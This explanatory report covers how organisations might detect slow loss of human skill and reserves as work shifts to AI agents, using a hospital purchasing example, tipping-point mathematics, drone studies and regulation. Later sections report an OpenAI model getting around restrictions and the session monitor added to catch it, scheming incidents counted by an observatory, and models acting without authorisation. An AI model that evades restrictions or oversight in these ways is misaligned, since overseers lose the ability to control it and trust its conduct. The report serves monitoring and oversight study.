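Suppose all 300 of the group's daily orders go to one distributor, which keeps a telephone desk for orders. While the agent handles 90% of the orders, staff phone in the other 30. Then the agent's share rises to 95% and the calls fall to 15. The distributor lays off a clerk, callers wait longer, and staff who are tired of waiting pass more orders to the agent. The distributor then lays off another clerk, and within a few months it closes the desk. This kind of loop, in which a change causes more of the same change, is called feedback.

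If the group now cuts the agent's share back to 90%, nobody answers the phone. The distributor might reopen the desk only if the group promised 60 calls a day, which would mean cutting the agent's share to 80%. So a share of 90% has two stable states, one with the desk open and one with it closed, and the group's history determines which one it is in. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

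Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, use a standard equation with the same property:

dx/dt = 3x − x³ + λ

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and λ is an outside pressure. When λ is 0, the system can rest at x = −1.73 or at x = 1.73. If it starts in the lower state and λ slowly increases, x rises gradually to −1. Once λ passes 2, the lower state no longer exists, and x jumps to about 2. Bringing λ back to 0 leaves x at 1.73. The system returns to the lower state only after λ falls below −2.

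### Why recovery slows down

Close to the point where a resting state disappears, the mathematics reduces to a simpler equation:

dx/dt = a − x²

The remaining margin is a. While a is positive, the system rests at x = √a. If something moves the system a small distance u from this point, x changes at a rate of a − (√a + u)², which is approximately −2√a · u. The disturbance therefore shrinks at a rate of 2√a, called the return rate.

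When a is 1, the return rate is 2, and a small disturbance halves in 0.35 units of time. When a falls to 0.04, the return rate is 0.4 and halving takes 1.73 units, five times as long. The return rate reaches zero at a = 0, and the slowing of recovery as a approaches that point is called critical slowing down.

The largest downward shock the system can recover from shrinks in the same proportion. The system doesn't come back if it is pushed below −√a, which is 2√a below its resting point. It recovers from a downward shock of 0.5 when that distance is 2, but tips when the distance is 0.4.

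Much of the slowing comes late, because losing three-quarters of the margin only halves the return rate. But the square of the return rate is 4a, so it falls in a straight line if the margin shrinks steadily. Ashwin and colleagues extend that line to forecast whether the system will tip within a set time. Even in their simplest simulations, the forecasts quickly became less accurate as that time got longer.

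### Reading the signs in ordinary records

Few hospitals would disturb their purchasing just to time its recovery. But late deliveries, staff illness and price changes disturb it anyway, and the usual warning signs rely on these small shocks. Suppose a monitor takes one reading per unit of time and a fresh shock arrives just before each reading. Then

next deviation = φ × this deviation + new shock

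where φ is the fraction of a deviation that is left after one interval, or e to the power of minus the return rate. It is also the correlation between one reading and the next, which statisticians call the lag-1 autocorrelation. In the example above, φ rises from e⁻², or 0.14, to e⁻⁰·⁴, or 0.67.

The readings also spread out more. If the shocks have variance σ² and are unrelated to earlier deviations, the variance V of the readings must satisfy V = φ²V + σ², which gives

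V = σ² / (1 − φ²)

It rises from 1.02σ² to 1.82σ² in the example, and it grows without limit as φ approaches 1.

Both signs can have other causes. A flu season with bigger swings in demand raises the variance even if recovery is no slower. A steady trend raises the autocorrelation. If the group's saline stock fell from 40 days' supply to 22 in equal monthly steps, 24 monthly readings would have an autocorrelation of 0.875, even with no disturbance. Analysts therefore subtract the trend first, and the result depends partly on how they subtract it.

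Real slowing doesn't always mean a tipping point is ahead, either. The busy reviewer in the earlier example took ten times as long as usual to clear a backlog, but because there is no hysteresis, the reviewer would recover quickly again as soon as fewer orders arrived.

### Damaged drones

Some of the best evidence that these signs work in an engineered system comes from drones. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) cut down one propeller at a time on a four-propeller drone, which then hovered or followed a course. "Loss of control" here means that the drone's software can no longer keep it steady and it shoots upwards, not that people lose control of an AI system.

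The drone could not fly stably at 30% damage, and in demanding conditions it sometimes lost control at 15%. The researchers analysed 247 flights of about a minute each, 50 of them undamaged, 105 at 10% damage and 92 at 15%. They calculated the autocorrelation of each rotor's speed over windows of 300 readings (0.6 seconds), then took the median for each rotor in each flight. A randomly chosen median from the flights with 10% damage was higher than one from the undamaged flights with probability 0.59, and at 15% damage the probability was 0.76. If damage had made no difference, it would have been 0.5.

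At 10% damage the drone still followed its course closely, so the signal appeared before performance visibly suffered. But a reading from one rotor in one flight would make a weak alarm. If the values for undamaged drones and for those with 15% damage followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm set midway between the two averages would catch about 69% of the damaged cases and go off in 31% of the undamaged ones. The true rates would differ somewhat, because the values varied more among damaged drones. The researchers also treated the four rotors of one flight as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

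All 247 flights ended without a crash, so they show that the signal tracks damage but not that it predicts a crash. Van Beers and colleagues say that the signal doesn't indicate how close a drone is to failure, and that it needs a reference measurement from a healthy drone. A drone that was already close to instability at its first measurement would therefore seem normal.

A later study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), did forecast losses of control, up to 0.9 seconds ahead. It used data from four drones, including 91 real losses of control. High autocorrelation alone gave too many false alarms, so the detector also checks whether recent readings look more like normal flight or like the approach to failure. The study left out collisions and sudden faults.

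Even a good signal may not have an obvious alarm threshold. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a pole that a computer balances upright on a moving cart. As the force pulling the pole over increased, the median autocorrelation rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and the pole stayed up in every run. At the next force setting, the pole fell in 98% of runs. In theory, autocorrelation approaches 1 at the tipping point, but an operator who waited for a median of 0.9 would have had no warning.

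### What 24 monthly readings can show

A hospital group that measures its staff's unaided work once a month has 24 readings after two years. It would need 25 years to collect the 300 that the drone produced in 0.6 seconds. The usual approximation for the standard error of an autocorrelation estimated from n readings is

√((1 − φ²) / n)

If the true autocorrelation is 0.5 and n is 24, the standard error is √(0.75/24), or about 0.18. An estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 even if the staff's ability to recover hasn't changed.

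Suppose the autocorrelation really rises from 0.5 over one 24-month period to 0.8 over the next. The standard error of the difference is about 0.22, so the rise of 0.3 is 1.4 standard errors, short of the two that researchers usually require. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the group would need about 97 monthly readings in each period, or 16 years in total.

If a disturbance takes a month to shrink by half, thirty daily readings in that month mostly record the same disturbance, so daily readings over the same two periods would raise the difference only from 1.4 standard errors to about 1.7.

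The group could choose something that recovers within days, such as the backlog of orders awaiting review, but that may not be what is about to tip. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a system with two rates of recovery. The slower one dominated the readings but was unrelated to the approaching tipping point, so the estimated return rate showed hardly any trend until shortly before the system tipped. Similarly, the backlog could keep clearing in two days for months while staff lost the ability to buy by hand.

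### Tipping without slowing down

Slowing down gives a warning only if the margin shrinks gradually. A large shock can tip a system whose margin has not shrunk at all. In the simple equation with a = 1, the system rests at 1 and the edge is at −1, so a shock of −2.1 pushes it over. The return rate stays at 2 until the shock, so it gives no warning. For the hospital group, such a shock might be the sudden bankruptcy of the agent's vendor, with the loss of the supplier records.

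Change can also be too fast for a system to follow, even if the same change would be harmless when spread over a longer time. Suppose the resting point itself moves at a speed c:

dx/dt = a − (x − ct)²

If the resting point stopped moving, small disturbances around it would shrink at a rate of 2√a. While it moves, the system can keep up only if the resting point's speed, c, is less than a. With a = 1, the system can follow a resting point that moves at 0.5 but not at 1.5. Similarly, buyers might cope with one new approval procedure a month for a year, but give up and hand everything to the agent if all twelve arrive in one week.

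*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of tipping points in the Earth system, explains that the usual signs are unreliable in both cases because they depend on disturbances being small and the resting point changing slowly. It also suggests other indicators, such as flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before settling in one. Buyers who abandon the telephone desk one week and return to it the next might be an example.

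Warnings can also fail in a cascade, where one system's tipping causes another to tip. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a slow "upstream" system that drives a faster "downstream" one, and tried to forecast the downstream system's tipping from its own record. The forecasts had some value when the upstream system exerted pressure throughout. When it exerted pressure only while it was tipping, the forecasts were no better than chance until that tipping had begun. If the distributor is about to abandon telephone orders, the group's own records may show no warning until it does, so the group has to watch the distributor too.

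The opposite error is to warn of a tipping point that never arrives. In another simulation by Ashwin and colleagues, the pressure rose towards the critical level and then fell back. Stability had declined, so extending the trend predicted a tipping that didn't happen. A manager who lets the agent's share grow for a year and then caps it at 90% could cause the same false alarm.

### Studies that include only collapses

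A warning signal can look very good if researchers examine only systems that collapsed. Suppose 10 of 100 purchasing departments lose the ability to work by hand, and 9 of those 10 had rising autocorrelation beforehand. Researchers who studied only those 10 would find the signal in 90% of cases. But if 45 of the other 90 departments had it too, only 9 of the 54 departments with the signal collapsed, or 17%. That is not much higher than the 10% rate across all 100 departments, so the signal would add little to a prediction.

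A system can tip by bad luck, without any change in its stability, if several shocks happen to push it the same way. That run of shocks looks like slow recovery in the data, so selecting systems because they collapsed can create a false warning signal. Ashwin and colleagues warn that analysts can also choose a variable, filter or threshold that gives accurate signals of past tipping points but may fail on future ones.

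No published study appears to have tested these signs on people's reliance on AI. The closest human case may be students who leave their courses. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports critical slowing down in 88.2% of students before they dropped out. To use this as an alarm, a school would also need to know how often it appears in students who stay. According to the study, a family event or a move can make a student disengage too quickly for any signal to appear.

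Results from other fields are mixed. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for collapsing honey bee colonies.

### A model of skill and delegation

All of this assumes that there is a tipping point to find, as does the call by Kulveit and colleagues for researchers to look for thresholds in human influence. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, derive one for skill from three assumptions: learning requires some existing skill, it also requires practice, and people forget what they don't use. Their model has two equations:

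dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human skill, D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and K is the AI's capability. All three run from 0 to 1. D̄ is the average delegation in the population.

The first equation describes skill. People learn at a rate α, but only from tasks they still do themselves, and they learn slowly if they know almost nothing or almost everything. They forget at a rate β on the tasks they delegate. The constant ε = 0.01 lets someone with no skill start learning again. The second equation describes delegation, which rises when the AI is more capable than the person (with strength γ) and when other people delegate (with strength δ).

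Park and colleagues' baseline values are 0.05 for α, 0.03 for β and 0.5 for both γ and δ. With these values, a buyer with a skill of 0.8 gains about 0.005 in skill per time step when delegating 10% of the work, but loses about 0.008 per step when delegating half. That loss widens the gap between K and H, which encourages more delegation and so lowers skill further.

For any K below 1, the equations have two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. If K is 0.85, a group that starts with a skill of 0.95 and 5% of its work delegated ends up with full skill, while one that starts with a skill of 0.8 and 10% delegated ends up with none.

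Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with some random variation, and recorded their average skill at the end of 200 steps:

| AI capability (K) | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

They put the threshold at about 0.85, where skill drops most steeply. They call this a paradox because a better AI system leaves people much less capable.

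### How well the evidence supports the model

According to the paper's main text, the equations themselves have their threshold at K = 1, and 0.85 appears only in the simulation with random variation, but the supplement gives 0.85 for both versions. The starting point may explain the discrepancy. The simulated people all began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks, and from there the second equation makes delegation rise at first whenever K is above 0.7. With a starting skill of 0.95, delegation would rise at first only when K was above 0.85. Park and colleagues varied their other settings, which moved the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92, but they didn't vary the starting skill when locating it.

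Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate to match studies in four fields, including the ones on Turkish pupils and Polish endoscopists. Each fit uses a single data point, the loss of skill after one period of exposure. For the endoscopists, a 21% fall over 12 weeks gives a rate of −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 per week. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, any other fall would have given a different rate that fitted just as perfectly. The formula also describes simple decay without feedback, so the fits can't provide evidence of a tipping point.

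Park and colleagues' main test uses 102 national results from the PISA school mathematics tests, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model matches these results closely, but the test uses each country's internet adoption, not its use of AI, in place of D in the first equation. It doesn't use the second equation, in which falling skill leads to more delegation, so it leaves out half of the loop. They also say that their model needs only three parameters, while rival models need 16 or 30, but they don't count the starting skill that the equation needs for each country.

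The paper estimates K for real AI systems by dividing their scores on four tests (knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by human experts' scores. In the paper's table, OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed the threshold by March 2023, with an average of 0.86. Correcting for a disputed bar exam result lowers that to 0.83, but GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. If exam scores were a good measure of K, human skill should already be declining.

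The model doesn't predict how soon anyone would notice, because the length of a step depends on how fast people forget. The simulation uses a forgetting rate of 0.03 per step. At the endoscopists' rate, a step lasts about a week and a half, and 200 steps take six years. At the rate that Park and colleagues estimate for airline pilots, a step lasts 15 months, and 200 steps take 250 years.

The claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker still. According to the supplement, if AI disappeared, people with no skill would need about 2,000 steps to regain half of full skill, which is one divided by the starting learning rate of 0.0005 per step. But learning speeds up as skill returns, and solving the equation gives about 92 steps. The model does imply that making the AI less capable would not help. Full delegation is stable at every value of K, so people who had lost the skill would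 go on delegating until something made them stop.

In the simulation, practicing without AI reduces skill loss but doesn't prevent it. When K is 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI leaves them with a skill level of 0.31 instead of 0.16. That is 92% more skill, but they still lose most of what they had. Requiring 40% leaves them with 0.53.

Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model. They say that current evidence supports the rates of forgetting but not the tipping point. They suggest testing whether skill drops abruptly as AI capability passes the threshold, and whether it fails to recover in the same way after AI is removed. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial removed the software and found no significant lasting loss, but its doctors had kept practising throughout, so the trial couldn't test recovery from a deep loss.

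### Testing the loop directly

The hospital group can look for the feedback itself instead of waiting for signs of it in a short and noisy record. Suppose delegating 10 more orders a day leaves staff able to place 6 fewer by hand, and managers respond by delegating another 5. Each round is half the size of the one before, so the next two add 2.5 and 1.25 orders, and the total settles at 20. Engineers call this ratio the loop's gain, which here is 0.5. With a gain of 0.9, the total would be 100 orders. With a gain of 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink, and delegation keeps growing until something else stops it.

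Like φ in the warning signs, the gain is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one round. Measuring the gain directly shows how far it is from 1, which the drone signal could not show.

The group could measure each half of the loop with a randomised trial. To test how delegation affects skill, it could give some buyers extra days of manual work and compare their unaided orders with other buyers' after three months. To test how skill affects delegation, it could offer refresher training to randomly chosen departments and see whether their managers then send fewer orders to the agent. If the estimate for each half could be wrong by 20%, a measured gain of 0.5 could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.72, which is still below 1.

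That result would apply only to the current level of delegation. A gain of 0.5 when the agent handles 60% of orders could rise above 1 at 90%, for example if the last experienced buyer leaves and nobody can train the others. The group would have to repeat the trials as the agent's share grows, but at a high share the group may no longer have enough skilled staff to run them.

Withdrawal tests can measure the return rate without relying on small fluctuations. In the earlier example, staff took four weeks to get back to 100 orders a day after the group switched the agent off. If they took six weeks in the same test a year later and ten the year after that, recovery would be slowing. The group would still have to rule out ordinary causes, such as more complicated orders or a smaller team.

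A trial reversal tests for hysteresis. Suppose a department's staff could place 20 orders a day by hand when the agent handled 80% of orders, but can place only 12 now that it handles 95%. The group cuts the agent's share back to 80% and waits. If staff can place 19 a day after three months, the loss was largely reversible. If they can still place only 12, the department may have passed a tipping point, or it may be recovering very slowly. Monthly readings of 12, 14 and 16 would point to slow recovery, and the group should then extend the trial before drawing a conclusion.

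A successful reversal in one department doesn't guarantee that the whole group could do the same. The department can borrow experienced buyers from its neighbours, which wouldn't be possible if every department went back to manual work at once. A reversal could also fail in one department but work for the whole group, because one department's calls may be too few to persuade the distributor to reopen its telephone desk.

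## Who can run these checks, and when should a reading lead to action?

The hospital group can run a trial reversal by itself, because it controls both its staff and the agent. But it can't see how many calls the distributor's telephone desk gets from other hospitals, and whether the desk stays open depends on that number. Most of the five questions raise the same difficulty, because the records needed to answer them belong to different organisations.

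### Who holds which record

For the purchasing agent, the records divide roughly like this:

| Question | What the agent's vendor sees | What the hospital group sees | What a regulator could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are alternatives narrowing? | which suppliers the agent favours across all customers | the time and cost of going back to a dropped supplier | suppliers leaving the market |
| Is dependence building? | how much work customers delegate | how staff perform without the agent | test results from many hospitals |
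| Is slack being used up? | the stock figures that the agent reads | boxes on the shelf, cash, reviewers' free time | several groups counting on one reserve |
| Does the system control a bottleneck? | how many customers it serves and which logins it holds | how long it would take to replace the agent | whether other vendors could take on its customers |
| Is a tipping point near? | how fast delegation is growing | the loop between skill and delegation | changes at other firms, such as the distributor |

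The last column describes what a regulator could learn if it asked. Even financial supervisors, who keep registers of critical providers, know little about how easily firms could replace the AI services they use.

For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and open-source investigation about how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI. They conclude that many of the most informative traces, such as a model's internal logs, are proprietary. The cloud companies and AI vendors with access to them aren't the organisations that currently monitor for AI risks. Outsiders can read procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which Bollinger and colleagues rate as easy to collect but only moderately useful. Outsiders see even less when an organisation runs an agent on its own machines.

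Bollinger and colleagues also found that oversight tends to weaken as agents prove useful. People review the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and gradually hand over decisions without meaning to. To detect this, a monitor has to watch how people respond to the agent, and most of the evidence for that is in the workplace. Bollinger and colleagues call their framework exploratory and have not validated it against real cases.

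### Linking the records, and the cost in privacy

Suppose a factory can make 8,000 bags of saline a week. One hospital group buys 3,000 and believes the factory could send it another 5,000 in an emergency. A second group buys 4,000 and believes that 4,000 are spare. Only 1,000 are spare, but neither group can work that out from its own records.

To find the true figure, the two groups have to link their orders. They may list the factory under different names, such as its brand and its owner, and count in different units, such as bags and cases of 20. They also have to use the same week and agree on who may see the result. For questions about dependence, they would need to match the agent's log to staff records from before the agent arrived.

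The groups could send their totals to a neutral body that returns only the spare capacity. Bollinger and colleagues propose a larger version of this, a federated monitor that is independent of AI developers and receives data under agreed rules. But with only two groups, the exact figure would reveal the other group's orders. The first group can subtract its own 3,000 bags and the 1,000 spare bags from 8,000 and learn that its neighbour buys 4,000. The neutral body could instead report only whether the spare capacity is above a level the groups chose in advance.

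Averages can expose staff in the same way. Suppose six buyers place an average of 10 orders a day by hand, or 60 in total. If one leaves and the average rises to 11, the remaining five place 55. Anyone with both totals can infer that the buyer who left placed 5 a day, if the others haven't changed their pace.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks. This conflict is sharpest for chatbots. The study of Claude conversations could not follow the same user over time because of privacy restrictions, and a monitor that did so would build up a file on each user's quarrels, illnesses and finances. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping a few running scores for each user and deleting the text, but then nobody could check whether the scores were right.

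A hospital group has an easier task, because it can tell staff what it records and why. It could show trainers each buyer's results, show managers only departmental figures, and rule out using the tests to decide pay or dismissals. Without such a rule, buyers would have good reason to resist the tests.

### What existing monitoring covers

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes its own check on whole sequences of actions. The company had allowed limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods, but it paused access because the model sometimes got around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had missed. It then added a monitor that checks each session, as it runs, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instructions or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model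 continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It published no detection or false-alarm rates, and nobody outside the company checked the result. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

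This trajectory-level check is meant to find out what a model is working towards during a session, so it wouldn't detect that users had forgotten how to do the work themselves, or that hundreds of permitted sessions had used up a reserve.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, counts incidents that users report in public. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI alongside signs of trouble and included a screenshot or a link to a chat. One language model cut these to 183,420, and a second scored those from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers don't share. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5, of which one scored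 8 and none scored 9.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 in October–November 2025 to 319 in February–March 2026. Posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7 times over the same period, so more talk about scheming can't easily explain the rise. More use of AI agents might explain it, since the incident rate per agent would have stayed about the same if people ran five times as many agents by the end. Posts on X don't show how many agents people run. The scoring also accepts some doubtful cases, because a post can score 5 with partial evidence or some concerns about its credibility.

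According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. If the counts are comparable, June was well below the 319 of February and March, so the count hasn't risen steadily. The Observatory says it probably undercounts, since someone has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and post about it. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), it wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves.

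Other trackers also count events. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. The OECD builds its monitor from news articles (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). A buyer who gets slightly slower every month produces no screenshot or news article, so none of these counts would include the loss.

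Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose something closer to the five questions. They want outside evaluators to test AI systems with simulations and expert attacks, then keep monitoring them after release. For young adults still learning a profession, their plan would track how well they perform tasks without help. For older workers, it would also track how often they override the system's mistakes. Like Li and colleagues, they argue that developers neglect slow harms such as lost skills.

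Williams and Scurrell haven't tested the plan, and judging by the figures they cite, it would probably be a big change. Fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use, and only 9% of small firms do. Of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 9% have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to monitor a system over time. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime" (text from activeMind.legal's *Article 72*). This is to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how these systems interact with other AI systems.

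The requirements include human oversight, so a conscientious provider might test whether reviewers still catch errors after two years. But the article doesn't require anyone to measure lost skills, shrinking reserves or the number of remaining suppliers. It also relies on data that customers "may" provide, although customers such as the hospital group hold most of the evidence about dependence. The Act separately requires providers to report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, but a gradual loss has no obvious day from which to count.

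The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It adopted the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026, and the law took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS (2026), a Slovenian regulator. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses named in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

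It is less clear whether the monitoring duty is also delayed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists 2 August 2026 as the date the articles on monitoring and incident reporting began to apply to some of the Annex I products. If that is right, their makers already need a monitoring system, but most of the requirements it is supposed to check compliance with don't apply until 2028. BILL, a legislative tracker that summarised the amendments before their adoption, lists a change replacing a common template for monitoring plans with guidance from the European Commission. That would give providers more freedom to choose what to measure.

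An agent that orders gloves and saline would probably not count as high-risk, so the hospital group shouldn't expect the Act to require its vendor to run these checks.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. Williams and Scurrell argue that high reporting thresholds in this law and the EU AI Act, together with companies' commercial interests, lead to severe undercounting of incidents. Like the EU duties, California's incident reporting doesn't require developers to measure cumulative change.

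A state that wanted audits to catch slow change would also have to measure loss against a fixed baseline, because losses within a yearly limit can still add up to a large total.

### Adding up small readings

Suppose the hospital group tests its staff's unaided output every month and records how far each result falls below the old average, measured in standard deviations (the typical month-to-month variation). Six tests give shortfalls of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. An alarm set to go off at 2 standard deviations would stay silent throughout, although staff have been below average six times in a row.

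A cumulative-sum rule, which engineers use in factory quality control, adds the shortfalls up:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest shortfall, Sₜ is the running sum, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The "max" keeps the sum from going below zero, so good months can't build up credit that hides a later decline. With an allowance of 0.25, the sum grows as follows:

| Month | Shortfall | Shortfall minus allowance | Running sum |
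|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 2.00 |

If the alarm threshold is 1.5, the alarm sounds in month 6. That threshold is only illustrative and would be too low for many purposes. Even if nothing had changed, random variation would push the sum past 1.5 about once every 12 readings, or once a year. With a threshold of 4, false alarms would come about once every 77 readings, or six years, but the group would need about 11 months to detect a lasting shortfall of 0.6 standard deviations, compared with about 4 months at the lower threshold. These figures assume that the readings follow a bell curve and are independent. If one bad month tends to lead to another, there will be more false alarms.

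The rule works only if the old average stays fixed. In *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, Shukla (2025) proposes alarm thresholds that follow a moving average of recent readings, along with a test for unusual combinations of readings. In simulations of agents drifting away from their goals, this method cut the false alarm rate from 4.5% to 0.9% and the average detection time from 12.3 seconds to 5.6, compared with fixed limits.

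Those results come from changes that take seconds. A moving average can hide a change that takes years, much as the stepwise baseline did with the saline stock. Shukla's default setting gives the newest reading a weight of 0.25 in the average. If staff's output worsened by 0.1 standard deviations a month, the latest reading would settle about 0.3 standard deviations below the moving average. After 24 months, output would be 2.4 standard deviations below where it started, but the gap from the moving average would never have reached an alarm limit of 2. The group could use a moving average to catch sudden faults and a cumulative sum to catch slow decline.

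Shukla also advises setting the alarm's sensitivity during a quiet period of normal operation. A check on dependence has to use a period before the agent is deployed, because a year of steady decline can also look quiet.

### How often an alarm is wrong

If the group tracks five indicators in each of 20 departments, it has 100 indicators. Suppose each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any monthly round, and they are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

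1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Over 24 months the group should expect 24 false alarms. Cutting each indicator's false-alarm rate to 0.05% would reduce the chance of any false alarm to about 5% a round, but stricter alarms would miss more real changes. Alternatively, the group could act only when the same indicator gives an alarm two months in a row. If the months are independent too, the chance that any indicator gives a false alarm in both months is about 1%, but the group would respond to real changes a month later.

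Real indicators are rarely independent. One flu season could lower the stock in every department and set off 20 alarms at once, so the group should look for a shared cause before treating them as 20 separate findings.

False alarms also matter a lot when the harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deployments are on a harmful path. A check that detects 80% of them will find 8. If it also gives false alarms for 5% of the other 990, it will flag another 49.5 on average. About 14% of the alarms (8 of 57.5) are then correct.

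A second check of the same quality, applied only to the flagged deployments, would leave 6.4 harmful and about 2.5 harmless ones flagged, so about 72% of the remaining alarms would be right. But the two checks together would find only 64% of the harmful deployments. The improvement also depends on the checks making different mistakes, so running the same test twice on staff who had a bad week would add little.

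The 1% in this example is invented, and nobody knows the real share of harmful paths among AI deployments. If the share were 10%, 64% of alarms from the first check alone would be right. The group can't judge how likely a single alarm is to be right without a rough idea of how common harmful paths are.

### Matching the response to the evidence

If only 14% of first alarms are right, switching the agent off at each one would be foolish. But ignoring them would waste what they do reveal, since an alarm has raised the chance of a problem from 1% to 14%. The group can choose from several responses:

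| Response | In purchasing | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure more | repeat the test, count the boxes by hand | after any single alarm |
| Restore reserves | reopen a dropped supplier's account, hold more stock, schedule days without the agent | when a second measurement agrees, or when the reserve would take months to rebuild |
| Limit scope | cap the agent's share of orders, remove its power to close accounts | when reserves keep falling despite attempts to restore them |
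| Withdraw | switch the agent off and buy by hand | when the risk of going on is greater than the cost of stopping |

Suppose a harmful path would cost the group $1 million. Restoring reserves costs $40,000 and would prevent $400,000 of the loss, while withdrawing the agent costs $300,000 and would prevent all of it. After the first alarm, which has a 14% chance of being right, restoring reserves gains about $16,000 on average, while withdrawal loses about $160,000. After a second alarm raises that chance to 72%, restoring reserves gains about $250,000 and withdrawal gains about $420,000, so withdrawal becomes the better choice.

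The order isn't fixed. If the agent starts buying the wrong ventilator valves, the group should switch it off immediately and investigate later. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ranks the ways people might lose control of AI by how many people they affect, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt the path towards harm. A small loss that is about to become permanent may deserve a faster response than a larger one that the group could reverse next year.

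The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades evidence for policymakers on five warning levels, starting with normal operation at Level 0. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute placed several incidents from the summer of 2026 at Level 2 because AI models had breached their boundaries and acted against real systems without authorisation. A warning level would be useful to the hospital group only if the group had also written down who must act on it and how quickly.

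The person who responds to a reading needs the power to act on it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which can prevent a failure, from oversight, which may find it only afterwards. They point out that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some form of control. An auditor who reads the agent's log in December can't stop an order it placed in March. The vendor could pause the agent but couldn't hire buyers or put gloves back in the storeroom. So the group's plan should name a different person for each response.

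### Why waiting for certainty can be too late

In the earlier example, staff could place 60 orders a day by hand, and 50 of the group's orders were urgent. Suppose the number they can place is now falling by 2 a month. The group suspects the agent is the cause, but it wants to run a 12-month controlled comparison before acting.

By the end of that year, staff can place only 36 orders a day. The group may be certain by then, but switching the agent off would leave 14 urgent orders unplaced every day. The group would have to keep using an agent it had decided to withdraw until it could hire and train more buyers.

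The alarm threshold should therefore allow for the time it takes to respond:

alarm threshold = safe minimum + monthly loss × (months to confirm + months to respond)

If the group needs two months to repeat the test and three months to hire and train buyers, the threshold is 50 + 2 × (2 + 3) = 60. Staff have already reached it, so the group should start preparing now, while staff can still cover every urgent order. It can run the controlled comparison at the same time. The group should use the fastest rate of loss it considers plausible, because if the loss speeds up, it will have less time than the formula allows.

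Some changes don't need such an early response. For example, a group that could hire a full team of temporary buyers within a week can wait for better evidence.

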